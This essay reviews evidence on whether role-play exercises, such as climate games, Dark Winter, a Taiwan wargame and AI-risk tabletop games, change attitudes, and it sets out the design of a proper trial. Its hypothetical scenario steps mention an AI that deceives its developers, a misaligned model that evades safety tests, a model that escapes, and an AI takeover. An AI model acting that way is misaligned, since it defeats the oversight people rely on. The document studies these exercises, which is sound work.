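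*Role-Play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) describes exercises closer to an official's work. In one of its two projects, more than 500 people in four coastal New England towns negotiated how a fictional town like theirs should prepare for floods and rising seas. Afterwards, players were more aware of local risks and more confident that their town could agree on a response. This is encouraging for organisers who want to reach local officials, because the players practised on a problem they would face. But this study also compared players before and after the game, rather than with similar people who hadn't played.

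Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, show how much a comparison group can matter. They randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to one of two kinds of online game. In the climate game, people played their future selves about a century from now and made choices during floods, fires, droughts, erosion and food shortages. In the other, they played a hero who fought winged beasts on a fictional island.

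The climate game had a strong emotional effect. Compared with people who had played the fantasy game, its British players scored more than one standard deviation higher on empathic concern, and its American players scored 0.72 standard deviations higher. The climate game's players also felt sadder and more helpless. Yet they were no more likely to believe that humans cause climate change, support any of three climate policies or sign a petition.

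In a British study, people who played a climate game became more willing to discuss climate change, but so did people who played a fantasy game. Both groups had read half a page about climate change before playing, which probably caused the increase. Without the fantasy game as a comparison, the researchers could easily have credited the whole increase to the climate game. AI exercises also begin with briefings, so organisers who rely on before-and-after surveys could make the same mistake.

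Muradova and Beauvais's study doesn't prove that World Climate fails. Its players sat alone at a screen for about 20 minutes, with nobody to bargain with. Every storyline also ended badly whatever they chose, and the researchers suspect that hopelessness discouraged people from acting. World Climate players can lower the projected temperature by improving their pledges. An AI exercise in which the rogue system wins whatever the players do may be closer to the online game in this respect. Scores in Britain also had limited room to rise, since people who had played the fantasy game already averaged 4.31 out of five on whether the climate is changing.

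### Students and newcomers

Teachers of politics have run role-plays for decades, and controlled studies of them give reason to temper organisers' enthusiasm. *Do Role-Playing Simulations Generate Measurable and Meaningful Outcomes?* (Raymond, 2010) compared international relations students who took part in a simulation with students who didn't, and found no significant difference in exam scores or in how students rated the course. *Building Knowledge?* (Krain and Lantis, 2006) compared a simulated global summit with ordinary teaching and found that students' knowledge increased in both groups. An exercise may therefore teach people a good deal, but no more than a decent seminar would.

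The most relevant recent experiments concern imagination rather than group play. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives after something had gone wrong, while an AI system suggested how each passage might continue. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. A participant might write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had trained too few. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

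Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story or scenario by experts on the same subject, and the other used the same writing system for an unrelated story, such as meeting a celebrity. Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to both risks than reading did, and the effect was almost the same size for each risk. The effect on policy views was much less consistent. The table compares these results with those of the climate games, in standard deviations.

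| Study | Compared with | Effect on feelings | Effect on policy views or intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooney-Varga and colleagues | The same players before the game | Urgency, 0.38 | Intention to act, 0.28 |
| Muradova and Beauvais, Britain | Players of a fantasy game | Empathic concern, 1.06 | None found on policy or petition |
| Muradova and Beauvais, United States | Players of a fantasy game | Empathic concern, 0.72 | None found on policy or petition |
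| Ashkinaze and colleagues, science funding | Readers of an expert's story | Closeness, 0.36 | Policy support, 0.16 |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, satellites | Readers of an expert's scenario | Closeness, 0.38 | Policy support, 0.54 |

The effect on support for science funding, compared with people who had written an unrelated story, was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. The effect for satellites was 0.67. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less. They also changed the questions between experiments, which may account for some of the difference. Like satellite security, AI risk is unfamiliar and technical, but it has become much more political, so it is hard to say which result an AI exercise would resemble.

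Among the people least familiar with science funding, writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, but it had almost no effect among the rest. If AI exercises work the same way, a history professor is more likely to change her mind than an AI researcher, and results from sessions full of specialists will underestimate how much the format can change newcomers' attitudes. Newcomers are also less able than specialists to notice errors in the scenario.

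### Months of argument that changed little

An alternative to playing is to have people who disagree about AI argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes and exchanged arguments about them. Eighty were experts and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Participants could win money for being persuasive as well as accurate.

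The debate barely narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks they read, talked and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The institute found moderate evidence against the explanation that the remaining disagreement came from a failure to engage with or understand the other side's case.

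Nobody has put the institute's sceptics through a game, so we don't know whether it would have moved them more than argument did. Someone who runs exercises could expect it to, because argument invites people to defend a position, while a player busy being Treasury Secretary has no position on AI to defend. The sceptics had also thought carefully about their forecasts, whereas most people who know little about AI haven't made any. An hour of clear explanation might move those people too, so a trial should compare the game with that.

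The tournament also recorded beliefs as numerical probabilities, and AI exercises should do the same. "More concerned" could describe someone whose estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.2% or someone whose estimate rose from 1% to 50%, and these two people would support very different policies.

### Whether players should change their minds

If a good trial found that players left an exercise more worried about AI, they might be right to worry, or the exercise might have misled them.

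In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People were more likely to expect the result they had imagined, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes that easier.

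Detail can have a similar effect. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second estimate should not have been higher, because any year with both events is also a year with a suspension. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, so the more specific story seemed more likely.

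An AI scenario may depend on a chain of events: a company automates its research, its model turns out to be misaligned, the safety tests miss this, and the government reacts too late. If each step has a 70% chance given the previous ones, the chance of all four is 24%. A player who found every step believable may feel that the ending was about as likely as each step. But other chains of events could lead to a similar disaster, so the total danger is higher than the chance of this one. An exercise that follows one story gives players no way to estimate how likely the others are.

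Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) reports an experiment in which students were told about an invented illness. Those asked to imagine having it with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Players who spend three hours unable to picture what the AI is doing might become less concerned for the same reason.

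The best defence of exercises is that many people start out underestimating the risk. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) found that people who learn about risks from their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight, often because they have never seen one. An official who has never considered that an AI might deceive its developers is effectively treating the chance as zero. If an exercise makes her consider it, her view has probably improved, even if she ends up slightly overestimating the chance.

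Ashkinaze and colleagues' results fit this defence. Their writing exercise mainly reduced the number of people who felt the issue had very little to do with their lives, and had less effect on people who already felt close to it. But they measured how close a risk felt rather than how likely people thought it was, so an exercise with the same effect might still leave players greatly overestimating how likely the risk is.

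World Climate gives players better evidence about real risks than any current AI exercise does, because its model closely reproduces the climate record since 1850 and players can change the model's assumptions. A player who becomes alarmed at a 3.3°C result has therefore learned something about the real climate. If an AI takes over in round four of an AI exercise, players learn only what a facilitator thought would happen, which may be an informed opinion but should be treated as an opinion.

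The AI 2027 exercise draws the AI's goals at random, so the result is no evidence about how real AI systems will turn out. This makes it possible to test whether players change their attitudes for good reasons. If groups with a dangerous AI left much more worried about real systems than groups with a friendly one, players would be basing their views on a chance result. If both groups changed by similar amounts, and could explain that they now saw how hard it is for developers to tell a dangerous AI from a friendly one, the change would be easier to defend. An organiser would only need to record the draw and hand out the same survey each time.

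Some changes of mind are also much easier to justify than others. A player may come to think that her department has nobody to call if an AI company reports that a model has escaped, and she can check this the next morning. A player who now expects superintelligence by 2028 needs evidence from outside the game to justify that belief.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Supporters of exercises often say that a single game can change what a government does, and Dark Winter is a favourite example. On 22 and 23 June 2001, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as President. The disease spread from three states to 25 in about two weeks of game time, and the players had 12 million usable doses of vaccine for a country of about 285 million people.

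The organisers briefed members of Congress and the administration. In November 2001 the government ordered another 155 million doses of vaccine, as part of a plan to have enough for every American. The order addressed the shortage that the players had faced, but that alone doesn't show that the game influenced the decision.

But the government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, the year before the game. It placed the larger order only after the attacks of 11 September, which came 11 weeks after Dark Winter, and after letters containing anthrax had killed five people. After those events, the government might have bought the vaccine even if nobody had played Dark Winter.

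The anthrax letters don't fully explain the purchase, because the government bought vaccine against smallpox, which, unlike anthrax, spreads from person to person. The order in 2000 shows that officials were already worried about smallpox before Dark Winter, so the exercise can't have created that worry, though it may have strengthened it at the right moment. Records from the officials who set the size of the November order would be better evidence. If they cited the vaccine shortage in the game, the exercise probably influenced the size of the order, though not necessarily the decision to place one.

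Dark Winter also shows why an exercise's influence should be judged separately from its accuracy. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. *Transmission Potential of Smallpox in Contemporary Populations* (Gani and Leach, 2001) estimated from past outbreaks that each would infect between 3.5 and 6 before any control measures. At the game's rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with about 43 to 216 at the paper's rates. Buying vaccine may have been wise at either rate, but the players had experienced an epidemic considerably worse than the historical record suggested.

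### The House China committee's Taiwan game

On 19 April 2023, members of the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party played a war game about Taiwan, in which they advised a fictional President. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran the game. The American side ran short of long-range missiles and had trouble getting help from allies. The committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, said afterwards that the United States must arm Taiwan "to the teeth" before a crisis began.

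Five weeks later the committee adopted *Ten for Taiwan*, a set of ten recommendations that included strengthening Taiwan's defences and weapons supplies. The timing and subject suggest that the game may have influenced the recommendations. The members were also serving politicians who could vote on policy, so this game could lead to action more directly than most.

However, Congress had authorised up to $10 billion in military grants for Taiwan in December 2022, four months before the game. In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, had published a widely read report on a set of wargames, which also warned about missile shortages. Gallagher had wanted to arm Taiwan for years, and the House had created his committee to recommend policies on China. The committee would probably have produced something on Taiwan that spring even without the game.

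The game may still have changed the order of priorities or persuaded a hesitant member. One test would be to compare members who played with members who missed it, taking into account what each had said and proposed beforehand. Drafts of the recommendations from before 19 April would help even more. If missile supplies moved from seventh to first in the week after the game, that would be fairly good evidence that the game had an effect. Without such a comparison, the simplest explanation is that people who already wanted to arm Taiwan arranged a game about it and gained a memorable way to make their case.

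Even if both games influenced institutions, they wouldn't show how often exercises do so. People remember Dark Winter because a large purchase followed it, and they forget most of the games after which nothing happened.

### What an adequate trial would need

A trial of an AI exercise would randomly assign people to play or to do something else, then compare the two groups' answers. The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect the trial is designed to detect. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable target because it lies within the range that World Climate's players reported.

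Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. These choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for each arm of a trial:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 people

The sample-size calculation assumes that each person's answer is independent, but people who play together influence one another and share the same session. If the facilitator is very good or the AI in the game is frightening, all 12 players may leave more worried than usual, and the twelfth player's answer then adds less information than an answer from someone outside the group. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, and 0.05 is a plausible assumption here, though nobody has measured it for AI exercises. Correcting for it multiplies the required sample by 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05, or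 1.55, so the trial needs about 271 people in each arm, which means 23 sessions of 12.

With another 23 groups in the comparison arm, the trial would need 46 sessions and 552 people, far more than a student group could manage. But RAND ran 52 sessions in a year. Fewer than half of those would have been enough for all the trial's games, though RAND would also have had to run the comparison groups and survey everyone.

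The number of sessions needed is sensitive to the assumptions. If the correlation within groups were 0.10, each arm would need 31 sessions. If the true effect were only 0.16, as Ashkinaze and colleagues found for science funding, each arm would need about 80. If only 42% of players returned usable surveys, as in World Climate, a session of 12 would yield about five responses, and each arm would need 42 sessions. Extra sessions would make up for the lost responses, but they wouldn't remove the bias if most of the people who dropped out had hated the game.

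The comparison group should spend the same amount of time on the same material. For example, an organiser could invite 24 people to each event, give them all the same briefing, and then randomly assign 12 to play and 12 to discuss the scenario with an expert. If both groups' attitudes changed equally, the organiser could drop the role-play to save effort. If the players' attitudes changed more, we would know that acting out the decisions had added something. A third group that did nothing until the trial ended would show the effect of the whole event, including the briefing.

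Everyone would answer the same questions before the event, immediately after it, and again after perhaps three months and a year. The questions should test knowledge briefly, ask for numerical estimates of several AI risks, and present policy choices that involve trade-offs, since almost anyone will support more safety if they have to give nothing up for it. An independent researcher should collect the answers, because players may not want to disappoint a facilitator who has just spent four hours running the exercise for them.

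What participants do after the exercise would be the hardest outcome to measure but probably the most useful. Researchers could record whether participants accepted an offer of a further briefing, or whether, a year later, their department had named someone to handle AI emergencies. A trial of the second outcome would need many more sessions, because each department would count as one result however many of its staff took part. A sensible first step would be to test whether, after three months, players remember what they learned.
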